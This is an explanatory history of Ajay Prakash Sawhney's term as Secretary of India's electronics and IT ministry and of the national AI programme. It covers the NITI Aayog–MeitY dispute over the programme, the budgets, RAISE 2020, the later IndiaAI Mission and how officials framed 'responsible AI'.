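# Ajay Prakash Sawhney and India's national AI programme, 2017–2022

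## Who is Ajay Prakash Sawhney, and what could a Secretary decide?

Ajay Prakash Sawhney is a retired Indian civil servant who was Secretary of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) from 23 June 2017 to 28 February 2022. A Secretary is the highest-ranking civil servant in an Indian ministry and serves under an elected minister. MeitY oversees the government's digital systems, the electronics industry and much of internet law, and it took on artificial intelligence during those years. It won the task of running the national AI programme, which the government had announced in its 2018 budget. It opened a national AI portal and held RAISE 2020, an online summit on "responsible AI". In June 2020, India helped found an international body called the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI).

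Sawhney was the ministry's top official throughout, but how much of this was his own work depends on what a Secretary can decide. An Indian Secretary, unlike an American one, is a permanent official who works under the minister, the politician at the head of the ministry.

### An engineer in the administrative service

Sawhney trained as a mechanical engineer at IIT Delhi, one of India's leading technical universities, according to *Shri. Ajay Prakash Sawhney*, a profile on INDIAai, the government's AI portal. In 1984 he joined the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), which fills the senior posts of the central and state governments. Each IAS officer belongs to the "cadre" of one state and moves between that state and Delhi over a career. Sawhney's cadre was Andhra Pradesh, in the south. Most officers are generalists, and his postings included a district, the state health department and the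 petroleum ministry, but he repeatedly returned to computing.

The first of the computing jobs was founding the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) in Hyderabad in 1998. Andhra Pradesh's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, wanted to turn the city into an IT capital, but companies complained that they could not find good engineers there. In recollections published by IIIT Hyderabad, Sawhney says he came back from a central government post because a senior colleague, R. Chandrashekhar, said that something big was happening. In mid-May 1998 the team made what Sawhney calls a "dramatic" decision to open in the same academic year. "I was the midwife required to deliver the institution," he says. A national entrance examination followed in June, and 50 students started on 2 September, studying in buildings meant for district offices and courts and living in the judges' quarters.

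The institute's anniversary history, IIIT Hyderabad's *25 Years Of IIITH*, credits many people with its creation. Naidu backed the idea. Chandrashekhar, then the state's IT secretary, also ran the state's industrial infrastructure corporation, where J. R. K. Rao assisted while also serving as the institute's first director-in-charge. Sawhney, as special officer, handled structures, administration and operations, and one of the first teachers remembers Sawhney as acting director that September. Narendra Ahuja became the first director and recruited many of the faculty, and Raj Reddy, a Turing Award winner, chaired the governing council. A later conference biography, ET Edge's *Ajay Prakash Sawhney*, says only that Sawhney "led the design and establishment" of the institute. That isn't plainly false, but a short biography of one person tends to leave out the rest of the team, and the same thing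 happens with the MeitY years.

Sawhney was later the state's IT secretary. INDIAai dates both the work on the institute and the IT post to 1999–2005, but the institute was founded in 1998. Sawhney was most likely special officer first and IT secretary afterwards, since Chandrashekhar held the IT post when the institute opened. INDIAai also credits Sawhney with attracting large investments to Hyderabad from Microsoft, Wipro and TCS.

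Sawhney's next computing job was in Delhi, as president and chief executive of the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), which manages many of MeitY's digital projects. SEMICON India's *Ajay Sawhney*, a speaker profile for a semiconductor trade event, dates this job to 2010–2012. Sawhney then moved to the petroleum ministry as Additional Secretary, one rank below Secretary, with seats on the boards of the state oil companies Indian Oil, ONGC and Oil India. Sawhney came to MeitY as Secretary in 2017 from oil and gas, but had already run the division that would carry out much of the ministry's early AI work.

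### The dates in office

Sawhney became Secretary of MeitY in June 2017, not in 2019 as some accounts say. On 21 June 2017 the Appointments Committee of the Cabinet, which fills the top posts in the civil service, announced a large reshuffle. Business Standard's *Cabinet committee appoints 12 new secretaries* (2017) lists Sawhney's promotion from the petroleum ministry to Secretary of MeitY, and the move of the outgoing Secretary, Aruna Sundararajan, to the Department of Telecommunications. A notification from that department (2017) dates the start of Sundararajan's new job to the forenoon of 23 June. It does not name Sawhney, so it only shows when the MeitY post became vacant. The Secretariat's *Ajay Prakash Sawhney*, an entry in a private tracker of officials' postings, gives the same day for Sawhney's arrival.

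Sundararajan returned to MeitY in March 2019 while Sawhney was on leave. Sinha reported in *Aruna Sundararajan IAS given addl charge as Secretary- MeitY* that she, then telecom secretary, would cover his post from 15 to 25 March.

Sawhney's end date follows from the retirement rules published by the Department of Personnel and Training, under which an IAS officer retires on the afternoon of the last day of the month in which the officer turns sixty. The Secretariat gives his date of birth as 4 February 1962, so he was due to retire on 28 February 2022. The rules let the government keep a few office-holders on for longer, among them the Cabinet Secretary and the home and defence secretaries, but the IT secretary is not on that list. Officers busy with budget work or with a committee about to wind up can get a short extension, but there is no sign that Sawhney received one. Ranjan (2022), in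 *2022 as a watershed for 1984-batch IAS*, reported on 28 February that Sawhney was retiring on reaching the age limit. IndianMandarins' *Appointments & recommendations (GoI)* (2022), which relays the personnel department's notifications of the same day, reports that K. Rajaraman, the telecom secretary, was taking temporary charge of MeitY "following the retirement" of Sawhney. One trade report, Tech Observer's *Top IAS Alkesh Kumar Sharma is new MeitY Secretary*, gives the date as 31 March, but this appears to be a mistake, as the report is about the permanent successor and mentions the retirement only in passing.

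That makes a term of four years and eight months. Sawhney served under two ministers: Ravi Shankar Prasad until July 2021, then Ashwini Vaishnaw.

### Who decides what

The division of power between minister and Secretary comes from the Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Transaction of Business) Rules, 1961*. Under Rule 3, the minister handles all the business of a ministry, in person or through others acting on the minister's "general or special directions". This is subject to consultation with other ministries, and some cases are reserved for the prime minister, the Cabinet or the president. Rule 11 makes the Secretary the administrative head of the department, responsible for the proper conduct of its business and for keeping to the rules. The Secretary is also the minister's principal adviser on policy.

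The word "general" in rule 3 gives a Secretary some discretion. A minister cannot read every file, so under a standing direction a Secretary may decide many things without asking again, such as who sits on an expert committee, what its terms are, which draft goes forward and which division does the work. A Secretary also shapes what the minister sees. An official who stays while ministers change has more influence in all these ways. But the authority belongs to the minister, who can overrule the Secretary and normally announces the result and answers for it in Parliament.

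A ministry cannot settle funding alone. Throughout Sawhney's term, the governing text was the Ministry of Finance's memorandum of 5 August 2016, *Appraisal and Approval of Public Funded Schemes and Projects*. A later finance ministry circular, which StaffNews reproduced in *Expenditure on Public funded Schemes and Projects*, confirms that the memorandum was still in force just before the new financial rules of April 2024. Officials first appraise a proposal, testing whether it is sound and properly costed. A higher authority then decides whether to commit the funds. For the largest schemes, that authority is the Cabinet, the group of senior ministers under the prime minister.

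The Expenditure Finance Committee, chaired by the finance ministry's expenditure secretary, appraises large schemes. The Secretary of the ministry seeking the money argues for its scheme as a member of the committee. Even if the committee supports the scheme, it can only recommend approval.

A national AI scheme therefore goes through several stages. MeitY's officials write the proposal under the Secretary, and the minister agrees to it. Other ministries with an interest in the scheme comment. The Expenditure Finance Committee reviews the costs and may cut the proposal or send it back. After the Cabinet approves the scheme, the minister announces it, and it returns to the Secretary, whose staff carry it out. The Secretary is involved at nearly every stage but doesn't make the final decision at any of the major ones. A Secretary can still badly damage a scheme through neglect or keep it going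 through persistence, though written records show little of either.

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, wrote the 2018 national AI strategy and for a time competed with MeitY to run the national AI programme. It can advise, draft policy and start pilots, but any large scheme it designs still needs funding through the same route and a body to carry it out.

The National e-Governance Division (NeGD), which Sawhney once headed, says it helps MeitY manage and carry out digital projects and gives technical advice to other ministries and the states. The ministry created it in 2009 inside a not-for-profit company, now the Digital India Corporation, and it is somewhat separate from the ministry itself. It also runs services, which according to IIM Visakhapatnam, a business school, include DigiLocker, for documents, and UMANG, a single app for many government services. NeGD was the natural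 choice when MeitY wanted an AI portal built or a training programme run. It reports to MeitY, so its output counts as the ministry's, but its own chief executive and staff did the work.

### Digital public infrastructure

Sawhney spent much of his term at MeitY working on digital public infrastructure (DPI), which officials of the time often called "public digital platforms". These are shared digital systems for identity, payments and documents that the state provides or sponsors, and on which public and private services are built. India has a well-known example of each. Aadhaar is a twelve-digit identity number tied to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, which a bank or a welfare office can use to check who someone is. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money instantly between accounts at different banks, whichever app the payer uses. DigiLocker holds official papers such as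 driving licences in digital form, so that an employer or a college can accept them without a photocopy.

Aadhaar, UPI and DigiLocker were all running before June 2017. The Unique Identification Authority of India issues Aadhaar numbers, the National Payments Corporation of India runs UPI, and NeGD runs DigiLocker.

### The trouble with credit

Conference biographies leave out most of these distinctions. The Internet Governance Forum's *H.E. Mr. Ajay Prakash Sawhney* credits Sawhney with bringing "tremendous focus" to UPI, DigiLocker and UMANG, to the government's online purchasing marketplace, to the Covid-19 apps Aarogya Setu and CoWIN, and to national digital schemes for health and education. It also credits him with contributing to policies on electronics, software, semiconductors, blockchain and 3D printing. ET Edge has a similar list, in which he "led" the drive for digital payments,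 "guided" the growth of Aadhaar and "initiated" a subsidy scheme for electronics factories. But the purchasing marketplace came under the commerce ministry, CoWIN and the health scheme under the health ministry, and the education scheme under the education ministry. MeitY may well have helped with all of these, and Sawhney may have pushed hard for that help, but the profiles cite no order, minute or report that shows whether either happened.

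SEMICON India goes further and wrongly says that Sawhney's work at NeGD in 2010–2012 was the starting point for the Aadhaar system. The government had already set up the Aadhaar authority in January 2009, and the authority issued the first numbers in 2010. The posts listed in the profile are real, but this error is a good reason to trust such pages for job titles and little else.

Awards have the same weakness. The trade magazine Dataquest made Sawhney its IT Person of the Year for 2021. In *The role of government in IT, as seen through our DQ awards*, Rajguru groups that prize with those for two of MeitY's ministers, Rajeev Chandrasekhar in 2023 and Vaishnaw in 2024, and takes all three as a sign of how busy the ministry had become. On that reading, the 2021 prize recognised MeitY rather than Sawhney personally.

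The promotional pages are even less useful on AI. Neither the Internet Governance Forum nor ET Edge mentions the national AI programme, RAISE 2020 or GPAI among Sawhney's achievements. The closest item is Bhashini, a government language technology project, which ET Edge lists. Perhaps semiconductors seemed more likely to impress an audience. There may also have been little to boast about in AI in 2022, since no large AI scheme had yet been funded.

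Official documents are better evidence, though what they can prove varies. A speech or interview by Sawhney is good evidence of what Sawhney was willing to say in public, though a serving official also repeats the government's line. An order Sawhney signed, or the report of a committee Sawhney chaired, establishes that Sawhney took part and bore some responsibility, even if the minister had asked for it. Most of the record is weaker evidence, consisting of press releases, ministers' speeches and announcements in MeitY's name. These show that the ministry acted while Sawhney was its senior official, but very few of its acts on AI can be attributed to Sawhney alone.

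## How did Sawhney's ministry come to run the national AI programme?

In his February 2018 budget speech, the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, asked NITI Aayog to set up the national AI programme. MeitY took over the programme more than two years later. The Cabinet did not approve money for it until March 2024, two years after Sawhney retired.

### The strategy and the four committees

On 8 February 2018 the Committee of Secretaries, a group of senior civil servants, asked NITI Aayog to write a national AI strategy, according to a government statement on SCC Online, a legal news site. NITI Aayog put a discussion paper on its website on 4 June.

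NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* picks health, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport as the five sectors in which the government would have to take the lead. It proposes Centres of Research Excellence for basic research and International Centres of Transformational AI to work with companies on applications. It also proposes a National AI Marketplace for data, data labelling and finished models. Amitabh Kant, NITI Aayog's chief executive, explains in the introduction that the paper deliberately leaves out costs and execution because they needed wider consultation. That left open who would run the programme and how much it would cost, and MeitY had its own views on both.

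By July 2018 MeitY had set up four expert committees, labelled A to D. Committee A, on platforms and data, wanted a National AI Resource Platform, an open hub for data, tools and literature with a common standard for describing them, according to Chronicle India's *Committee on Platforms and Data for AI*. Committee B looked for "national missions". It mainly proposed a mission for each sector (from farming and water to law and finance), common platforms for ministries' data, and public "grand challenges", according to Chronicle India's *Committee on Leveraging AI for identifying National Missions in Key Sectors*. Committee D, on cybersecurity, safety, law and ethics, called for AI tools to defend against cyberattacks, research on the weaknesses of AI systems, contests to find teams worth funding, and infrastructure for anonymising large datasets, according to Chronicle India's *Committee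 on Cyber Security, Safety, Legal and Ethical Issues*.

R. Chandrashekhar chaired Committee C, which dealt with skills, research and policy. His call had brought Sawhney back to Hyderabad in 1998, and he had since been Secretary of MeitY and president of NASSCOM, the IT industry's trade body. The members included academics and an Nvidia representative, but not Sawhney. MeitY's *Report of Committee – C* (2019) recommends that NITI Aayog set up a National Council on AI with a permanent secretariat inside MeitY. Loosely coordinated centres of excellence across the country would have government money and industry partners. The committee advised light regulation, with no new controls on the use of AI for the time being, except over data. It preferred applying existing technology to doing basic research.

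The cover of the committee's report is dated July 2019, but parts of the text are clearly older, since they describe NITI Aayog and MeitY as still working on a national strategy. NITI Aayog had published its strategy in June 2018. The committee proposed that NITI Aayog set direction and MeitY house the permanent staff, which is close to what the government chose in 2020.

### Two plans for one programme

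NITI Aayog and MeitY both asked for money in 2019, NITI Aayog first. In May, *NITI Aayog Proposes INR 7,500 Crore Investment for AI-Development* (Singal, 2019) reported its plan for a new institutional framework. By August the finance ministry's Expenditure Finance Committee had cleared a version at Rs 7,000 crore, and NITI Aayog was preparing to take it to the Cabinet. MeitY sent the same committee a much smaller proposal. Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*, an Economic Times story, describes both proposals.

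| | NITI Aayog's plan | MeitY's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Rs 7,000 crore (70 billion rupees) | Rs 400 crore (4 billion rupees) |
| Research | Five centres of research excellence | No research centres reported |
| Applications | 20 centres for "transformational AI" | Applications and trials in health and education |
| Computing | AIRAWAT, a cloud computing platform | No computing platform reported |
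| Information | No portal reported | A national AI portal |

MeitY had also announced a national AI centre in January 2019. Analytics Insight reports that the ministry's own estimate for the programme was a little higher, at Rs 470–480 crore. NITI Aayog's plan was at least about fifteen times as large on either figure. NITI Aayog wanted to build research institutions and computing power for the whole country, while MeitY wanted to show that AI could work in public services.

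Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY's Conflict Over AI Mission* misprints these sums as "7 Cr" and "4 Cr". The first figure is a thousand times too small and the second a hundred times too small, which makes the two plans look much closer in size than they were. *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles* (Hunt, 2019) gives the correct amounts of 70 billion and 4 billion rupees, then worth about $987 million and $56 million.

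The dispute peaked in August 2019, when MeitY officials complained at a meeting between ministries that NITI Aayog's plan overlapped with their own work in many places. The complaint was verbal, according to Electronics B2B, and they had objected before. Entrackr reported that MeitY believed the AI mission belonged to it and asked the finance ministry to intervene. A NITI Aayog official replied that AI "cannot be a monopoly of one ministry" and should be a national movement in which every department adopted it without duplicating another's work.

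Both sides had reasonable claims to the programme. NITI Aayog had its mandate from the budget speech and a cleared proposal. MeitY had the technical staff and agencies to run a large scheme, which a think tank like NITI Aayog mostly lacks. Nearly all public information about the dispute comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the Economic Times, and none of these accounts quotes Sawhney.

The matter remained unsettled after the finance ministry cleared the larger plan. In *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal*, Roychoudhury and Alawadhi blamed the delay to the national AI centre on a "long-standing tiff" over which body would anchor the project. They expected a task force under K. VijayRaghavan, the government's principal scientific adviser, to choose projects, but he was given a different job first.

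### The VijayRaghavan committee

In late October 2019 the government asked VijayRaghavan, a professor and former Secretary of the biotechnology department, to chair a four-member committee on the dispute. The other members were Kant, NITI Aayog's chief executive; Sawhney, the Secretary of MeitY; and the Secretary of the Department of Science and Technology. Kant and Sawhney were thus also parties to the dispute. Hunt reports that the committee was to eliminate duplicated work and specify which agency would do what. A senior NITI Aayog official insisted then that there was no tension between the two bodies, but the need for a committee suggests otherwise.

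Sawhney's seat came with the office. It is the clearest sign of Sawhney's involvement in the dispute, though what Sawhney argued there is unknown.

The committee did not reach a decision quickly. On 11 December 2019 the planning minister, Rao Inderjit Singh, told Parliament that the details of implementing the 2018 strategy were still "being finalised", according to the Ministry of Planning's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). His only firm commitment was that the science department's existing research mission would follow the strategy in its AI work.

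The decision became public in October 2020. MeitY would implement the programme, and NITI Aayog would help with planning and support. In a considerable retreat from the earlier remark about monopolies, a NITI Aayog official told the Economic Times that the think tank had supplied the strategy and, with a few exceptions, did not run programmes itself.

MeitY had won control of the programme, but its plan would now look more like NITI Aayog's. Communications Today reported that the ministry was drafting a new proposal with a budget "close" to NITI Aayog's. MeitY had earlier asked for Rs 400 crore and was now about to ask for nearly Rs 7,000 crore. The proposal would keep some elements of the earlier plan, add new ones and absorb the centres of excellence that the government already ran in fields such as AI, financial technology and farming.

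### Sixty days

On 3 October 2020, two days before the RAISE 2020 summit opened, Kant told reporters that the proposal was on its way to the Cabinet. He hoped for approval "within a month or so" and then asked for "another 60 days", according to Telangana Today's *Meity to seek Cabinet approval for policy on AI-based programmes* (2020). He added that MeitY would drive the proposal and that the Expenditure Finance Committee had already approved it. He presumably meant the 2019 clearance of NITI Aayog's plan, since MeitY was still writing its own. Abhishek Singh, who headed NeGD, also said that MeitY would go to the Cabinet soon.

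Sawhney also spoke to the press, but the report includes no promise from him about dates or money. He said that AI would bring India a tremendous opportunity if the country used its pool of talent to solve problems. Language was one of the many problems he said AI could address, because India has 22 regional languages and people who know only one of them cannot communicate with those who speak the others.

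Sixty days from 3 October was 2 December 2020. The Cabinet did not approve the programme by then, or at any time before Sawhney retired.

The ministry's budgets, which a parliamentary committee examines each year, confirm that it never received the money. The Standing Committee on Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2021-22)* (2021) lists MeitY's spending by scheme and has no line for a national AI programme. A five-year scheme of nearly Rs 7,000 crore would have needed about Rs 1,400 crore a year, but the line most likely to include it, for all research and development in IT and electronics, was only Rs 700 crore.

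The Secretary of MeitY told that committee on 10 February 2021 how the new money was allocated. The budget had risen by about 41 per cent, to Rs 9,720 crore. Rs 1,651 crore of the increase went to electronics manufacturing and Rs 1,280 crore to digital payments. The rest of the budget was about Rs 110 crore lower than the year before.

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2022-23)* (2022) has no AI programme in the next year's table either. MeitY had asked for Rs 1,422 crore for research and development, which included a language translation project, and got Rs 598 crore. Subsidies for making electronics got Rs 5,300 crore. On 25 February 2022, three days before Sawhney's retirement, the Secretary told the committee that the ministry's budget had grown about three and a half times since 2017–18. The Secretary explained that the ministry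 had stopped trying to do most of the work inside government and was trying "to create an ecosystem" around each important technology.

The government gave no public reason for the proposal's failure, but the pandemic probably contributed a good deal. The finance ministry cut Rs 1,349 crore from MeitY's budget for 2020–21 and limited its monthly spending to 5 per cent of the annual budget from April to October 2020. That was a bad time to bring a large new scheme to the Cabinet. MeitY's fresh draft may also have needed a new appraisal, which would have used up much of Kant's sixty days. But the pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because MeitY's total budget rose sharply in both of the following years, when the government funded factories and digital payments but not AI.

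### What the ministry launched meanwhile

The ministry could start smaller projects without the Cabinet. On 30 May 2020 it launched two, the national AI portal INDIAai and a school programme called Responsible AI for Youth.

The portal had been part of the Rs 400 crore plan, and Committee C had designed one in an annexe to its report. MeitY would own it, NASSCOM would coordinate the partners, and the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, would supply the technology. The design included research papers, datasets and startup profiles, but also a career finder, book summaries and "Day in the Life of" posts. In the last of its five phases, the team would track traffic to the site. Sanjay Dhotre, a junior minister at MeitY, later described the finished portal to Parliament as a single repository of the country's AI initiatives, according to Chronicle India's *Artificial Intelligence*.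 The portal was useful for reference, but it could not replace the research centres and computing power in NITI Aayog's plan.

Responsible AI for Youth was for pupils in classes 8 to 12 of government schools. NeGD ran it with Intel India, and the school education department supported it. CBSE's *"Responsible AI for Youth" a National Programme for Government schools* (2020), a notice from a national school board, sets out three phases:

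- In the first, each state or territory would nominate 10, 15 or 20 teachers, depending on how many districts it had. Each teacher would pick 25 to 50 pupils for online training, and the pupils would submit ideas for socially useful AI projects in 60-second videos.
- In the second, the organisers would choose the best 100 ideas and invite the pupils behind them to boot camps, or to online sessions if Covid-19 required it. With help from Intel's coaches, the pupils would then build their projects.
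- In the third, 50 projects would go to a national showcase, and an independent panel would pick the top 20.

The notice is inconsistent about the number of teachers, since its selection rules set a flat 10 for each state or territory. At that rate, India's 36 states and territories would have sent 360 teachers, along with 9,000 to 18,000 pupils. Intel was to cover the tools, materials and logistics for the boot camps and the showcase.

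These are plans from a notice dated 17 June 2020. They do not show how many pupils finished the training or what they learned, and no independent evaluation appears to exist. The top 20 projects would also be little evidence of what the training did for everyone else, because teachers chose promising pupils and the organisers then chose the best of their ideas.

The minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, launched the school programme. DQINDIA's *Intel India and Government of India Launch Program to Promote Artificial Intelligence* names Prasad but includes no remarks from Sawhney.

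### The IndiaAI Mission

MeitY started again after Sawhney left. Seven working groups wrote a report on centres of excellence, a national platform for data sets and a public-private computing platform, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI report released by MeitY*. In March 2024 the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years. That budget is nearly one and a half times that of NITI Aayog's 2019 plan, before adjusting for inflation, and about 26 times that of MeitY's. A division under MeitY runs the mission, so the ministry kept the role it had won in 2020.

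Computing is the largest part of the mission, which gives startups and researchers cheap access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The initial target was 10,000 GPUs. By December 2025 the mission had reached 38,000, at a subsidised price of Rs 65 an hour, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025). In July 2026 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised more capacity, as Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) reported. By August the mission had ordered a 1.1-exaflop system, which can do about a billion billion calculations a second, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). In October, Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that 14 companies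 had successfully bid to supply GPUs.

Use is harder to judge than supply. By August 2026 the mission had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, which 38,000 GPUs running without a break would get through in about ten days. The figure may leave out separate allotments to companies building large models, so the chips aren't necessarily idle, but the number of chips alone is a poor measure of success.

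A parliamentary committee also found that the mission spent little early on, and the government halved its allocation for 2026–27, ThePrint reported in *IT committee flags funding cuts and delays*. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to the mission's priorities. Computing subsidies take over 40 per cent of the budget, although computing gets cheaper every year without public help. Sahdev sees India's real advantage in its many languages and would spend more of the money on data, but concedes that Indian teams have already used the subsidised GPUs to build their own models.

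The mission keeps much of the 2019 plans, and most of the expensive parts come from NITI Aayog's plan. The computing scheme serves the same purpose as AIRAWAT, though the mission relies on outside providers for much of the capacity. The government's AI centres of excellence, 58 of which it had approved by August 2026, roughly correspond to NITI Aayog's 25 centres. The main ones cover health, agriculture, sustainable cities and education, which are all the sectors in the 2018 strategy except transport. The split between basic and applied centres seems to have gone.

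MeitY's plan included applications, which are now a pillar of the mission, and a portal, whose name the whole programme now uses. By July 2025, 30 applications had been approved. AIKosh, which closely resembles Committee A's resource platform, had more than 5,500 data sets and 251 AI models by December 2025. MeitY built it with NeGD and a private company, according to IMPRI's *Accessing AI Data*. NeGD also runs a newer school programme, YUVAi, for the same classes as Responsible AI for Youth.

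The biggest addition is support for Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Neither 2019 plan was reported to include this. By August 2026 the government had selected 12 proposals for large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, and eight for small language models.

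## What did Sawhney and the ministry mean by "responsible AI"?

In his public statements in 2020, Sawhney mostly used "responsible AI" to mean AI whose benefits reached everyone. The prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the IT minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, added warnings about weapons, bias and privacy. MeitY made safety central to its policy only after Sawhney retired, and by late 2026 it was preparing to consult the public on AI regulation.

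### RAISE 2020

The full name of RAISE 2020, the government's first AI summit, was "Responsible AI for Social Empowerment". According to IndiaAI, Abhishek Singh, the head of NeGD, told reporters that the prime minister had wanted a summit of experts from industry and universities. Singh said the name reflected a wish to "leverage responsible AI practices for enabling the masses".

On 26 February 2020, Sawhney chaired the Delhi meeting that launched the government's first AI summit, where he and five other MeitY and NeGD officials met industry representatives. The guests included the main business associations, Intel, IBM, Oracle, Amazon's cloud division and some AI startups, according to India Education Diary's *Government of India announces Maiden Summit on Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces the official announcement. The announcement lists no consumer group, trade union or digital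 rights organisation, though its guest list is incomplete. The government planned to hold the summit in New Delhi on 11–12 April, although a note by the National e-Governance Division (2020) gives 10–12 April. After Covid-19 arrived, MeitY and NITI Aayog held the event online from 5 to 9 October.

Sawhney was prominent throughout the week but was not the main speaker. The agenda published by IndiaAI allots Modi fifteen minutes at the opening and Sawhney two, for the vote of thanks. Later that evening Sawhney gave a talk alongside Amitabh Kant of NITI Aayog and Raj Reddy, who had chaired IIIT Hyderabad's governing council. Sawhney also sat on the panel for the startup contest, discussed digital platforms with a McKinsey partner, joined a session on India's AI roadmap and spoke for ten minutes at the close.

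By the end there had been 48 sessions and 320 speakers from 21 countries, according to IndiaAI's *How MeitY spearheaded India's AI ambitions in 2020*. Most sessions were about using AI in areas such as farm supply chains, hospitals, maps and school lessons. No session title mentioned safety, but roughly ten were about responsibility or governance. Those sessions covered regulation, consent to the use of data, "ethics by design" and explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can follow.

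Some guests were specific about what responsibility requires. T. Rabi Sankar of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, wanted lawful and transparent sourcing of data, confidentiality, and accountable access, according to India Education Diary's *Experts discuss advancements in AI, its role in driving social impact*. The official account of the session on regulation is less specific. It quotes only Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who predicted that India would almost inevitably become an AI superpower.

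The startup contest had named categories for healthcare, agriculture, education, language, and mobility, but none for finding bias or testing whether a system was safe. It drew 299 entries, and the organisers showed 21 at the summit. Fifteen won and six received special mentions, according to Singh (2020), a writer for the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law. The first prize in each sector was Rs 20 lakh (2 million rupees). SigTuple, which builds AI tools for medical screening, won in healthcare, and one of the two education winners worked on detecting autism early.

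The published attendance figures vary because they come from different days and count different things. Telangana Today reported that 38,700 people from 125 countries had registered by 3 October. Registrations reached 61,000 around the opening, according to Elets eGov's *RAISE 2020*, and 70,000 on the second day. The official count on the last day was more than 79,000 people from 147 countries, but India Education Diary's *India startups leading movement on AI innovations to create solutions* wrongly describes them as having "participated". IndiaAI's later account gives nearly 80,000 registrations and close to 40,000 people who used the summit platform, or about half of those who registered. An unknown number watched on social media.

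### Sawhney's statements

In his best-known line on AI, from the February announcement, Sawhney said that India, with its wealth of data, could be "the world's leading AI laboratory" and eventually transform lives globally. In the September announcement, reproduced by the Embassy of India, Cairo, as *Prime Minister Narendra Modi to inaugurate the summit* (2020), he called AI "a catalyst across industries" that could speed up development.

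Neither line is strong evidence of Sawhney's own thinking. The September announcement attributed the phrase "AI laboratory of the world" to Kant, whose quotation also included the data-rich environment and the transformed lives. Press officers probably drafted the words and moved them from one official to another. During the summit they also tried "AI garage of the world".

Sawhney's remarks in live conversation are more useful. At the press briefing of 3 October, for example, he suggested that AI could translate between India's languages. This was also the government's position. Reddy and Modi made the same point at the opening, and MeitY was already developing a translation programme, which later became Bhashini.

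The other came on 6 October, in the conversation about digital platforms. Noshir Kaka of McKinsey had just estimated that AI and data could add $500 billion to India's economy within four to five years. Sawhney replied that the blueprint for a digital platform for agriculture was well advanced. He added that "AI services should aim to reach the last man in the queue" and that the benefits should reach farmers, students, health workers and "the common man".

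This is the closest Sawhney came to defining responsible AI, and it concerns how widely AI's benefits are distributed. The definition has merit because a service that works only in English, or only on an expensive phone, leaves out most of the people a ministry is supposed to serve. Officials can also check whether a platform meets it by counting the farmers who use the platform and the languages it covers.

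But a service that reaches everyone can still be bad. Wrong advice about when to sow from an AI system on the farm platform would do far more damage if it reached ten million farmers than if it reached a thousand. The wider the reach, the more it matters who tests the system, who notices its mistakes and who compensates the people harmed. The laboratory image also leaves questions about consent and complaints. People in a laboratory experiment normally consent to it and can complain if it goes wrong, but Sawhney did not explain how the Indians whose data made the country so attractive could do either.

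None of Sawhney's reported remarks on AI from 2020 deals with safety testing, accountability or the loss of human control over AI. The September statement mentions "Responsible AI", but only as the last of ten summit tracks, after health, farming and finance. Official accounts of the opening talk and closing address don't quote Sawhney, who may have raised these subjects there. The ministry knew about them, since one of its expert committees had called for research on the weaknesses of AI systems.

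### What Modi and Prasad added

Modi's opening speech was also mostly about his hopes for AI in farming, health, traffic and disaster management, but it went further than Sawhney on the dangers. Modi called "algorithm transparency" the key to trust and said accountability was equally important (Embassy of India, Cairo, *Text of PM's address at the inauguration*, 2020). He also wanted the world protected from "non-state actors" using AI as a weapon, a term that would cover terrorist groups but not governments and their armies.

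Modi came closest of the three to the question of control. He asked how people could keep their "intellectual edge" over machines and said that human intelligence should always stay "a few steps ahead of AI", but he offered no method for this. He also described a system that could report on a child's aptitudes, using records that parents, teachers and friends would keep as they observed the child up to adulthood. He presented this as a way to help young people find the right career. The idea raises privacy concerns, and he did not discuss who would hold the records.

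Prasad was more concrete about bias. In *AI*, an article published shortly before the summit, he wrote that face recognition must not show racial or ethnic bias, and that news and social media systems must not favour a political ideology. He expected AI to replace some jobs and create others, as computers had done, and promised retraining. On privacy, he pointed to a data protection bill then before Parliament. He also warned that "rogue elements" abroad could use technology to disrupt the peace, and gave the recent protests against India's citizenship law as an example. That example stretches the idea of AI risk a long way, to cover the government's dispute with its critics.

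In Indian ministries, politicians normally speak about values while the Secretary talks about delivery, so Sawhney's silence on risk may reflect the job more than any personal view. The same emphasis continued under a later Secretary, S. Krishnan, who in October 2025 called for "inclusive mechanisms" to let people benefit from AI, according to Digital India, the government's digital programme.

### Joining the Global Partnership

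Four months before the summit, India had accepted a broader definition of responsible AI than Sawhney's. On 15 June 2020, India, thirteen other countries and the European Union founded GPAI. The *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) committed them to supporting AI that was "human-centric" and consistent with human rights, fundamental freedoms and "shared democratic values". Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would study responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Their first task was to find ways to use AI against Covid-19.

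To define those values, the founders referred to a set of AI principles adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. India is not an OECD member and did not need to be, because non-members could also adhere to the principles. GPAI asked countries that applied later whether they would do so.

There are five principles for AI systems:

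- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Sawhney's "last man in the queue" fits under the first of the five principles India had endorsed. Modi's speech covered transparency and accountability, and Prasad's article covered fairness. The three men gave the least attention that autumn to the fourth principle, robustness and safety.

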